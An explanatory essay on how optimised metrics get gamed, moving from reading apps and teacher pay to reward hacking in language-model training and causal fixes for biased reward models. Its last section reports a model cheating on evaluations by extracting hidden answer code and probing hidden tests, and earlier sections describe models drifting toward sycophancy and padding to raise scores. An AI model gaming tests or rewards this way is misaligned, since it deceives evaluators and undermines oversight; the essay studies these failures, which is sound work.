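A hospital that manages its comparison group in this way can profit even if everyone is right about the effect of surgery. Similarly, a metric can be gamed even when its effect on the outcome is proven. A trial of the reading app's reminders could correctly find that one more unit of reading raises comprehension by 0.2, but offering prizes for recorded minutes could still increase them greatly with little change in comprehension.

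### Faked records

The app doesn't observe reading. It observes that a book is open on a lit screen, and counts that as reading. If R is recorded minutes, M is real reading and F is idle screen time, then

R = M + F

The trial's 0.2 belongs to M. Suppose the prizes add one unit to R, of which 30 per cent is reading and 70 per cent is an idle screen. The gain in comprehension is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.06

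A bigger prize may achieve even less than this suggests. Each extra minute of real reading is more tiring than the last, while leaving the tablet on is about equally easy every time, apart from a small risk of getting caught. A child who is willing to do both will read until another minute of reading takes more effort than leaving the tablet on for a minute, then earn the rest of the prize by leaving it on. After that point, raising the prize adds recorded minutes but no reading.

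The best response to this kind of gaming is to check the recorded minutes. If the app pauses unless pages turn at a plausible speed, or asks a question at the end of each chapter, leaving it idle takes more effort, so the child reads for longer before doing that. A good check adds some minutes of real reading as well as removing false ones, but it also gives people a reason to look for a way to fake reading that passes the check.

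People who game a metric can be very persistent. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a case from Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. A con artist spent several months generating records on 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Phone use may well be good evidence about real borrowers, but these records were fabricated.

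Sometimes a faked number has effects of its own. Teachers in New York used to push pupils' marks over the pass line in school-leaving exams. Dee, Dobbie, Jacob and Rockoff (2019) found that an inflated mark, though it reflected no extra learning, raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points and lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10.

### Effort taken from other work

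Even when records are honest, rewarding a metric can harm the outcome by drawing effort away from unmeasured work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this in 1991, with paying teachers by test scores as one example.

In a simple version, a teacher puts effort a into tested skills and effort b into untested ones, such as curiosity and clear speaking. The school pays a bonus of w for each unit of a. The teacher's cost is

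½a² + ½b² + kab − s(a + b)

where s is the satisfaction of teaching, which is why the teacher works on both without any bonus. A positive k means that the tasks compete, so that work on one makes work on the other more tiring. The teacher maximises wa minus this cost, which gives two conditions:

a + kb = s + w

b + ka = s

Solving the equations shows that each extra unit of bonus raises tested work, a, by 1/(1 − k²) and lowers untested work, b, by k/(1 − k²). If k = 0.5, tested work rises by 1.33 and untested work falls by 0.67.

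Whether pupils gain depends on how much the untested work is worth to them. In the table, a unit of tested work is worth 1 to them. The last column gives the bonus that maximises the pupils' benefit minus the teacher's cost.

| Value of a unit of untested work | Effect on pupils of one more unit of bonus | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.33 | 1 |
| 1 | +0.67 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.67 | −0.5 |

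In the last row the school would do best to penalise high scores, even though tested skills are good for pupils and the bonus increases them. A trial that gave pupils extra lessons in tested skills, on top of their usual lessons, would correctly find a benefit of 1, but it couldn't show what the teacher would give up to earn the bonus.

If v is the value of untested work, the best bonus is 1 − kv. Holmström and Milgrom also allow for luck in the scores, which makes a bonus risky for the teacher. The formula becomes

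best bonus = (1 − kv) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

where σ² is the variance of the luck and r measures how much the teacher dislikes risk. With k = 0.5, v = 1 and rσ² = 1, the best bonus falls from 0.5 to about 0.29.

Some tasks help each other. If wide reading makes it easier to teach the tested vocabulary, k is negative, and the school should pay a bonus larger than the tested skill is worth on its own. With k = −0.5 and v = 1, the best bonus before allowing for risk is 1.5. When tasks compete, Holmström and Milgrom suggest splitting them between jobs. For example, a tutor could earn a bonus for drilling arithmetic while the class teacher gets a fixed salary.

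### What a metric leaves out

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell took this further with a mathematical result about artificial intelligence, which shows what happens when someone pushes a metric as far as it will go. Neth explains and criticises the result in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

In one of Neth's examples, we care about two things, happiness x and beauty y, and the value of the world is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that

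2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Beauty is hard to measure, so the metric is x alone. The table follows one path from a starting point of 3 for each.

| Stage | x | y | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend the spare resources on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Take some resources from y | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Take everything from y | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The highest attainable total is about 6.64, with x and y both at 3.32. With y held fixed, an extra unit of x always adds exactly 1 to the total, so anyone who had measured that effect would have been right. But gaining the last quarter of a unit of x means giving up two units of y.

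Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising the metric drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. Suppose the metric is at its maximum and some omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature a little would free resources, and spending them on a measured feature would raise the metric, so the metric could not have been at its maximum.

This shows what happens to the neglected features, but not that the world gets worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a mathematical condition, compactness, under which optimising the metric can do any amount of damage. Neth objects that the damage also requires neglected features to be able to fall far enough. If the example starts with x and y at 2, maximising x raises the total from 4 to 4.25. He also objects that compactness rules out any scale of value with a lowest point, although metrics can clearly fail when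 there is a limit to how bad things can get.

His replacement is easier to apply. It requires that some neglected feature is now above its minimum, and that every attainable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The condition holds when x and y start at 3, because no world without beauty can have a value above 4.25, but it fails when they start at 2. A school can apply the test by asking whether it would accept the best possible exam results in exchange for having no art, sport or play.

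The theorem describes only the end of the process, not how quickly things go wrong. It also assumes that reducing a neglected feature always frees resources. This is true of sleep, which competes with reading for a child's time, but not of motivation, because a motivated child needs fewer reminders to read the same amount. Reducing motivation would therefore not help an app maximise minutes.

Neth considers optimising a metric until things start to get worse, then looking for a better one. This requires knowing only whether the true value is rising or falling, and in the example it would stop optimisation soon after the spare resources ran out. But the harm may take years to appear and may have another cause. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead suggest continually changing the metric to cover the features that currently matter most and least. Neth replies that this requires measuring every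 feature and its effect on value, and that someone who could do so would have little need for a metric.

### Test scores before and after stakes

A causal estimate may also be out of date because researchers made it before anyone had a reason to game the metric. The best evidence comes from school tests. In two 2014 papers, Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff linked the school records of about 2.5 million American children to tax records. They measured each teacher's "value added", or how much pupils' scores rise compared with what their earlier scores and background predict. One year with a teacher whose value added was one standard deviation higher raised pupils' earnings at age 28 by about 1.3 per cent.

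Chetty and colleagues checked whether the better teachers simply had better pupils by looking at teachers who moved between schools or year groups. Scores changed almost exactly as the teachers' value added predicted. Jesse Rothstein reproduced these results with data from North Carolina, but argued in 2017 that the test was invalid because teachers' moves coincided with changes in how well prepared the pupils were. After adjusting for this, he found a moderate bias, perhaps 10 to 35 per cent as large as teachers' true effects when both are measured as variances. He also found that the results for later life depended too much on the choice of control variables to support strong conclusions. Chetty and colleagues replied that the coincidence was partly an artefact, because the same earlier scores were used in calculating both value added and pupils' preparation.

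Even if Chetty and colleagues are right, their estimates come from teachers whose pay and jobs mostly didn't depend on value added. They warned that high stakes could make the measure less informative by encouraging teaching to the test or cheating.

Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt had already documented cheating in a 2003 study of Chicago schools. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained unlikely runs of identical answers. They estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year, and that cheating responded to incentives. When the district retested some classes under supervision in 2002, the suspected classes' scores fell by more than a year's progress on average. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains.

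Most teachers don't cheat, but they still respond to incentives. Jacob reported in 2005 that scores in Chicago rose sharply after the city attached consequences to its test. Younger pupils did no better on a separate state test without such consequences. Schools also spent less time on science and social studies, and placed more children in special education.

Experiments that paid teachers for test results have had very different outcomes.

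| Scheme | Scores on the rewarded tests | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, prizes in 50 of 100 primary schools | Up 0.14 standard deviations in the second year | More exam preparation but no better attendance by teachers; the gains did not last after the prizes ended |
| Andhra Pradesh, India, bonuses in 200 of 300 rural schools | Up 0.27 in maths and 0.17 in language after two years | Scores also rose in subjects that earned no bonus |
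| Nashville, bonuses of up to $15,000 offered to a random half of about 300 maths teachers | No overall gain | |

The Kenyan result (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) looks like gaming, while the Indian one (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) looks like improvement. In terms of the multitask model, the Indian teachers may have had effort to spare, so the bonus took little away from other subjects. In the Nashville experiment (Springer and colleagues, 2010), the reward seems to have changed very little.

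None of these trials followed pupils into work. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) followed pupils from Texas high schools in the 1990s, which received ratings based on exam results. Schools at risk of the lowest rating raised their scores, and their pupils were later more likely to finish a four-year degree and earned more at 25. Schools within reach of a higher rating produced no overall benefit, and their low-scoring pupils ended up with much less education and lower earnings. These schools had put more low scorers into special education, which kept those pupils' results out of the rating. So the link between test scores and earnings held under only one of the two kinds of pressure, even though the state and the exam were the same.

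### Estimating how people will manipulate a rule

If gaming depends on what is easy to change, a designer can try to measure that in advance. Björkegren and colleagues did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app imitated those of digital lenders, which are widely used in Kenya. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, cites an estimate that 27 per cent of adults there had a digital loan outstanding.

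The app recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones. In some weeks participants could ignore the app and still get paid, which revealed their normal behaviour. In other weeks it paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. If changing a behaviour by d costs ½cd², then someone who earns β for each unit will change it by

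d = β / c

so the responses reveal c. It came to about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A reward of one cent each would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.

The researchers then built two kinds of rule for guessing traits such as income or intelligence from phone use. An ordinary rule relied on the behaviors that had predicted the trait in normal weeks. A robust rule also allowed for how people would respond to the rule. For income, the ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the robust rule deducted 0.107. The weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake, fell much less, from 0.625 to 0.542.

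In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some saw only that message. Others also saw the formula. According to an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the app explained it in everyday language and provided sliders for working out the payment. The table shows the typical gap between what people received and what they would have received if the payment had been based on their true trait.

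| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the formula was shown, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent smaller than the ordinary rule's, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the improvement was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent. Publishing the robust rule instead gave an error only 9 per cent above that of the hidden ordinary rule.

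This is rare evidence from real people with real money at stake, but it has limits. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the published ordinary rule, but the actual error was $4.64, so people manipulated their behaviour less than predicted. Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with, explaining only about 3 per cent of the variation in income. And because sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer or more intelligent, the experiment tested only whether a rule can still predict a fixed trait while people game it. Schools and the makers of reading apps want the trait itself to improve. For that, they would need to know how much effort or money each way of raising the metric takes, and how each affects the outcome.

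Measuring these costs need not take a long experiment. The appendix reports that using only one rewarded week per person, averaged over many random draws, gave almost the same costs as the full data. Asking people to guess how others would respond was less reliable, as the guesses of 171 people had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

### Secrecy, chance and extra measures

Manheim describes several ways to make a metric harder to game without estimating anyone's costs. The simplest is to keep it secret. The Kenyan results suggest that this can work for a while, since the ordinary rule did much better when people couldn't see it. People who had only the message to go on changed the relevant behaviour in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

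Keeping a metric secret is hard because people tend to work out what earns rewards as they collect them, and managers who are judged by the results may leak it. England's phonics check, in which six-year-olds read 40 words aloud, shows the difficulty. Manheim notes that it began as a way to find children at risk of reading problems but soon became a way to judge schools. In its first two years, teachers knew that the pass mark was 32, and suspiciously many children scored exactly 32. The government then withheld the mark until after the test. The spike at 32 shrank but didn't disappear, perhaps because the mark kept turning out to be 32.

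Randomisation keeps the rules public but leaves part of the result to chance. Suppose an exam will cover one of five topics and a teacher has ten hours to prepare the class. If the teacher knows the topic, they will spend all ten hours on it. If the school picks the topic at random after the lessons, and the first hours on each topic help most, the teacher does best to spend two hours on each. Manheim warns that people may see the lottery as unfair or stop trying, and that random weights won't reflect what matters most. Randomisation also doesn't stop a teacher from changing wrong answers on students' answer sheets.

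Diversification means adding more measures, which directly addresses the problem of neglected features. Manheim points out that when reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's rating, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Even a rough extra measure can help a lot. In Neth's example, a metric of x + ¼y gives beauty only a quarter of its proper weight, but maximising it leads to x = 4 and y = 2, for a total value of 6 instead of 4.25. However, more tests take up more teaching time, and they don't help if the same trick works on all of them. Neth adds that a set of metrics can still leave out something that nobody knows how to measure.

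The designer can also choose the metric after people have acted, which Manheim calls post hoc specification. People then have no definite metric to game, but this approach risks favouritism and delays feedback. He suggests publishing a list of measures in advance and keeping only the right to drop some of them later. A school, for example, then has less reason to inflate a score because it knows the score may not count.

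Another option is to reward people for reaching a standard but not for exceeding it, which removes the pressure to push a metric to extremes. But even this can backfire. Manheim cites a safety expert who observed that once regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines began to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

All these methods make gaming less rewarding, but several also make it harder for people to see what they should do. This matters little to a pupil studying for an exam with secret questions, because the goal is obvious, but much more to a loan applicant who wants to know how to qualify.

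### Re-estimating the link

A designer who can't foresee every response can keep checking whether the metric still works, usually by retraining a prediction rule on recent behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues show that this can fail badly. In one simulation, an ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the original data but about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,490, but retraining again produced nearly the original rule, and the error rose to about 4,210. Each new rule fitted the way people had responded to the previous one. A rule designed to account for these responses in advance had an error of about 7, though in this simulation the designer knew how the difficulty of manipulation varied across people.

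*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that optimising a metric is useful only as long as improvements in the outcome match improvements in the metric, and that this matters more than how well the two correlate. The talk compares optimising a metric to the Watt governor, a device that regulates steam engines. When an engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens, so the supply of steam keeps adjusting to match demand.

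One way to apply this is to raise the pressure in steps and measure the outcome at each step. For example, the reading app could increase its prizes four times, each time for a random half of the children, and measure comprehension with a test that earns no prize.

| Step | Extra recorded minutes | Extra comprehension | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
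| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.06 | 0.28 |

The app should go back to the third step, or to the second if prizes are expensive. A team that compared only the largest prizes with none would find an average gain of 0.07 per unit and conclude that the prizes were working.

These checks become harder as the gain shrinks, which is when they matter most. If the noise N has a variance of 1, comprehension has a variance of about 2, because children also differ in motivation and reading time. The app then needs about 800 children in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.20, and about 80,000 for a gain of 0.02. It would be more practical to raise the prizes again only if the last increase produced a clear gain than to keep raising them until there is proof of harm, though this would sometimes mean stopping too early.

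### Can understanding keep up?

Causal understanding may grow more slowly than the power to optimise. The reading app's developers can measure minutes within a week, but they have to wait six months to measure comprehension. In that time they could try thousands of designs, and the more they try, the more likely they are to find one that raises minutes in a way nobody thought of.

Suppose one design in 500 exploits a flaw in how the app counts minutes, and any such design records more minutes than every design that doesn't. If the team tries ten designs and picks the one with the most minutes, it has a 2 per cent chance of picking an exploit. With 100 designs the chance is 18 per cent, and with 1,000 it is 86 per cent. The team knows just as much about how reading affects comprehension in all three cases. Neth expects the problem to be especially serious for AI systems, because their developers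 already optimise very hard and will probably optimise harder as computing power grows.

The team could test just the winning design against comprehension before launching it, which takes one trial instead of a thousand. But if the team had tried 1,000 designs, the six-month trial would usually show that the winner was an exploit, and the runner-up might well be another. Searching fewer designs would often lead to a real improvement sooner. More computing power may also help people analyse causes and spot flaws in the count, but it can't make children's comprehension develop faster. A school that cares about earnings at 28 would have to wait about twenty years, so it has to rely on earlier measures, which people can also game.

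## Do causal methods stop language models from gaming their reward scores?

The same problem is severe for developers of language models, because even a short training run can test 100,000 answers against a single score. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can often supply that score. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reward models are still valuable for counselling and fiction, because those fields have no such check.

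To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices under this formula:

probability that people prefer answer 1 = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. The developers then train the language model to maximise

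average score − β × (departure from the starting model)

The departure measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved, and β sets its weight. Here, the score is the metric and the quality of the answers is the outcome.

Besides length, a reward model may learn to favour tidy formatting and agreement with the user, because these are often more common among the preferred answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, points out that such features are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training shifts the language model towards them.

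### The causal graph

| Arrow | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt → quality and irrelevant features | A request for an essay leads to a long answer |
| Writer's habits → quality and irrelevant features | Careful writers check their facts and also write more |
| Quality → human label | People choose the correct answer |
| Irrelevant features → human label | People choose the longer answer without checking it |
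| Quality → score | The reward model detects a factual error |
| Irrelevant features → score | The reward model adds points for length |

The score is a downstream metric, so raising it does not improve quality. Causal methods therefore serve a different purpose here than in the reading app. They are meant to remove the last arrow in the table, so that the score can rise only if quality does.

That arrow can arise in two ways. The writer's habits may confound the relationship between length and the label, or the people comparing answers may prefer long ones. In the second case, length does cause the label, and a randomised experiment on those people would confirm it. Whether to remove the effect then depends on whether their preference is a mistake or part of what makes an answer good for them.

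### Measuring an effect by rewriting

Before developers remove an attribute's effect on the reward score, they need to know how large it is. To measure this, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, ask a language model to change only that attribute of an answer, then compare the scores. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because the long answers may also be better.

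Unfortunately, the rewriter also changes other things. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, and measured the effect of beginning with a vowel on the score, which should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. The comparison suggests that beginning with a vowel costs two points:

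−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

Their solution is to rewrite the review again, so that it begins with a vowel once more. This version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, because neither has typos:

−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

Over many reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero while the single-rewrite estimate got steadily worse as the researchers added more typos. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

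The side effects cancel on average if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions and those changes add the same amount to the score whatever the value of the attribute under study. The first condition would fail if the rewriter added useful facts when lengthening an answer and removed them when shortening it. The double rewrite would then count the value of the facts as an effect of length. Careful instructions can help. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the rewriter to make vague answers more precise while keeping their length roughly the same.

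When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, they found that length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison suggested. They conclude that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. However, in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found problems with length in five high-quality reward models, along with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence. Even a small effect can matter, because training may push a feature such as length far beyond its range in ordinary answers. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how an effect on the score changes the behaviour of a model trained on that score.

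### Making the score ignore a chosen feature

One family of methods trains the reward model to be invariant, which means that changing an irrelevant feature leaves the score unchanged. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, thought it too hard to create the altered answers needed to enforce this directly, such as a 50-word version of a 100-word answer. They used a weaker condition, that scores should be statistically independent of the feature. For length, they sort answers into bins and minimise

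−average of log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) + λ × (differences between the bins' score distributions)

The first term is the ordinary training objective. The second, weighted by λ, uses maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is larger when two distributions differ more. An "unconditional" version compares all the answers in each bin, while a "conditional" version makes separate comparisons among the preferred answers and among the rejected ones.

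Independence does not guarantee invariance. Suppose half the prompts ask for essays, where long answers score 1 and short ones score 0, and half ask for facts, where the scores are reversed. Long and short answers then have identical score distributions, but changing an answer's length always changes its score. The independence condition can also penalise a good reward model. If careful writers produce longer and better answers, a score that depends only on quality will be higher for long answers on average. The conditional version should reduce this second problem, because it compares answers of more similar quality.

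Wang and colleagues tested both versions with an 8-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | Conditional version | Unconditional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which all 50 sampled answers said "Yes, you are right." | 92.7% | 19.8% | 62.6% |
| Bias from mentioning price in Yelp reviews (0 means none) | 18.9 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| Accuracy in judging film reviews that mention music | 74.0% | 55.7% | 88.4% |
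| Average discrimination score (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

The first row comes from 1,727 artificial examples in which the researchers put "Yes, you are right." in the preferred answer 80 per cent of the time and in the rejected answer otherwise. The method greatly reduced how often the phrase appeared. But the user in the prompts suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true, and the test doesn't show that the method would stop a model from agreeing with a user who is wrong.

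For the next two rows, the researchers filtered reviews so that all the positive ones mentioned a particular topic. The conditional version nearly eliminated the bias about price, but on film reviews it made the model much less accurate. The last row shows how much age, race and gender affected decisions such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. Both versions reduced these effects, with little apparent loss of general usefulness.

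Later work applies the invariance to other parts of the system. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the reward model's internal representation of an answer into factors that should affect the score and those that should not. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains the language model itself to behave similarly when only the demographic details in a prompt change, because ordinary reward models and training methods don't enforce this.

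### Altering one attribute at a time

The other family of methods starts from the qualities that should affect a response's reward. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues developed one such method, Crome, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025).

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.

2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version in each pair.

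3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Both answers are now useless, so the reward model learns to treat them as tied, whatever their length or style.

4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

If Δ is the difference between two scores, the loss for a tied pair is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

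The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Using unrelated questions means that nobody has to list the irrelevant features. Paraphrasing an answer would also vary its style, but might change its meaning. However, the reward model could fit these ties by learning that length counts only when an answer addresses the question.

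The original data were about 60,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the new pairs made the training set about 3.5 times as large. The baselines were an ordinary reward model and RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions. The table shows how often each reward model picked the better answer, using versions that compare two answers directly and are built on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2.

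| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback comparisons not used in training | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, a standard test of reward models | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench, RewardBench with superficial changes | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Crome did no better on data like its training data but clearly better elsewhere, as one would expect if it relied less on accidental features of that data. Superficial changes, such as added quotation marks or typos, still made it much less accurate. With a weaker rewriter, Gemma 3, its accuracy fell to 85.2 per cent on RewardBench and 67.9 per cent on reWordBench. These scores were still better than the baselines, but the drop suggests that the quality of the rewrites matters.

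Newer methods create or choose the pairs differently. *DynaCF* (2026) alters answers by fixed rules instead of asking a language model to rewrite them freely, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks the most useful ties when developers can train on only some of them. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) avoids altered pairs and strengthens the link between what the prompt asks for and the score. It reports a gain of 3.6 per cent on RewardBench for a 9-billion-parameter model.

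### Who decides what is irrelevant?

In Wang and colleagues' method, the developers decide which attributes determine quality. They claim that the model learns "true" causality, and a footnote explains that "true" means what the user believes to be true. In Crome, another language model names the attributes that matter. Srivastava and colleagues give politeness as an example of a feature that doesn't determine quality, but a person in distress might well disagree.

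Some features are also a problem only when repeated. A counsellor can reasonably begin one reply with "Okay", but not most replies. Baldo and colleagues used a reward model for counselling to train a language model, and the share of its replies that began this way rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect this repetition, however accurate each score is.

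Developers can search for features they had not thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, then adds a suspected superficial feature to answers that people had rejected. Training on the altered answers teaches the reward model that the feature does not improve a worse answer. The method addresses only features that the search finds.

### When removing one bias creates another

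Even when developers correctly identify an irrelevant feature, removing it can make another one worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed too much confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both problems.

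An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose long answers tend to be more hedged, so length and confidence each have variance 1 and a covariance of −0.5. The reward model adds 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence. If both features are normally distributed and β = 1, training shifts their averages by

length: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75

confidence: 1 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1 = 0

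The push towards longer, more hedged answers exactly offsets the reward for confidence. If the developers remove the reward for length, the shifts become

length: 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25

confidence: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The reward for confidence was 0.5 per unit all along, so measuring it on a fixed set of old answers would reveal no change. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or goes too far, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. Testers also need to examine the answers the model gives after training on the corrected score, and to track several features at once. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported the evidence needed to show that a correction had succeeded.

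A correction can also reverse a bias. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a learned score that initially favoured short answers. Answers became 35 per cent shorter during training with no correction for length, and 34 per cent longer with the full correction. The fully corrected model also reached the highest accuracy on a test of competition mathematics, so a change in length alone doesn't show that a correction has failed.

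### Do the gains last as optimisation increases?

Srivastava and colleagues had Crome and an ordinary reward model each pick one of N answers to each prompt, and they raised N to increase the selection. GPT-4 then compared the two choices. With 4 answers, Crome won 28 per cent of comparisons and lost 14 per cent, and with 32 answers it won 45 per cent and lost 22 per cent. Excluding ties, Crome won about two-thirds of comparisons in both cases, so its advantage lasted from 4 to 32 answers.

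The safety results are less encouraging, because Crome slowed the rise in harmful answers but did not stop it. As the number of answers to choose from rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful prompts that led to a harmful answer rose from 32.8 to 42.1 per cent with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2 to 39.4 per cent with Crome. Choosing among 32 answers also puts much less pressure on the score than training a model on it does.

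Baldo and colleagues studied that stronger pressure by training language models for 200 steps, with 512 answers in each step, and checking them against separate benchmarks. When they used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising but the benchmark results eventually fell. Almost every story from the creative-writing model eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Their remedy is to update the score during training. Every five steps, another language model examines 32 recent answers and looks for undesirable behaviour in those with above-average scores. It can then add a penalty for that behaviour to the score.

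| Benchmark | Reward model alone: best, then final | With penalties: best, then final |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69, then 3.37 | 3.92, then 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9, then 54.8 | 62.1, then 60.5 |

The penalties helped considerably, though results still declined a little after their peak. This method doesn't estimate causal effects, since it never tests whether a behaviour raised the score or merely accompanied something that did. Its advantage is that it keeps checking for new problems as the model changes. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had found, but the language model still learned to game it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly criticises existing defences, including causal ones, because they typically either require developers to know the irrelevant features in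 advance or repair the reward model once and then stop monitoring it.

### Who judges the answers?

Much of the evidence for these methods relies on other models' judgements. GPT-4 judged the answers that Crome selected, and another model decided whether the answers it selected for harmful prompts were harmful. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check that their models remained generally useful. If the judge gives higher scores to confident or well-formatted answers, a reward model with the same bias will appear to do well. Srivastava and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as human preference data, but GPT-4 produced its ratings too. However, they also tested Crome on school mathematics problems, which have known answers, and it did better than the baselines.

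Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling reward model on clinical psychologists' judgements, but the language model still gamed it. They also cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating models' answers, even though they used shared, calibrated criteria. To find out whether a counselling model helps people, researchers would need to follow its users and measure how they are doing.

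### Cheating on automatic checks

Automatic checks avoid the biases of human and model judges, but models can game them too. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported an example from its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In some tasks, the model exploited flaws in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. It extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer to one task, and in another case it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

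| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

These scores show how much a capability estimate can depend on how evaluators treat gaming. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Because these are evaluation scores and METR was not testing causal reward models, the result doesn't show whether such models work.
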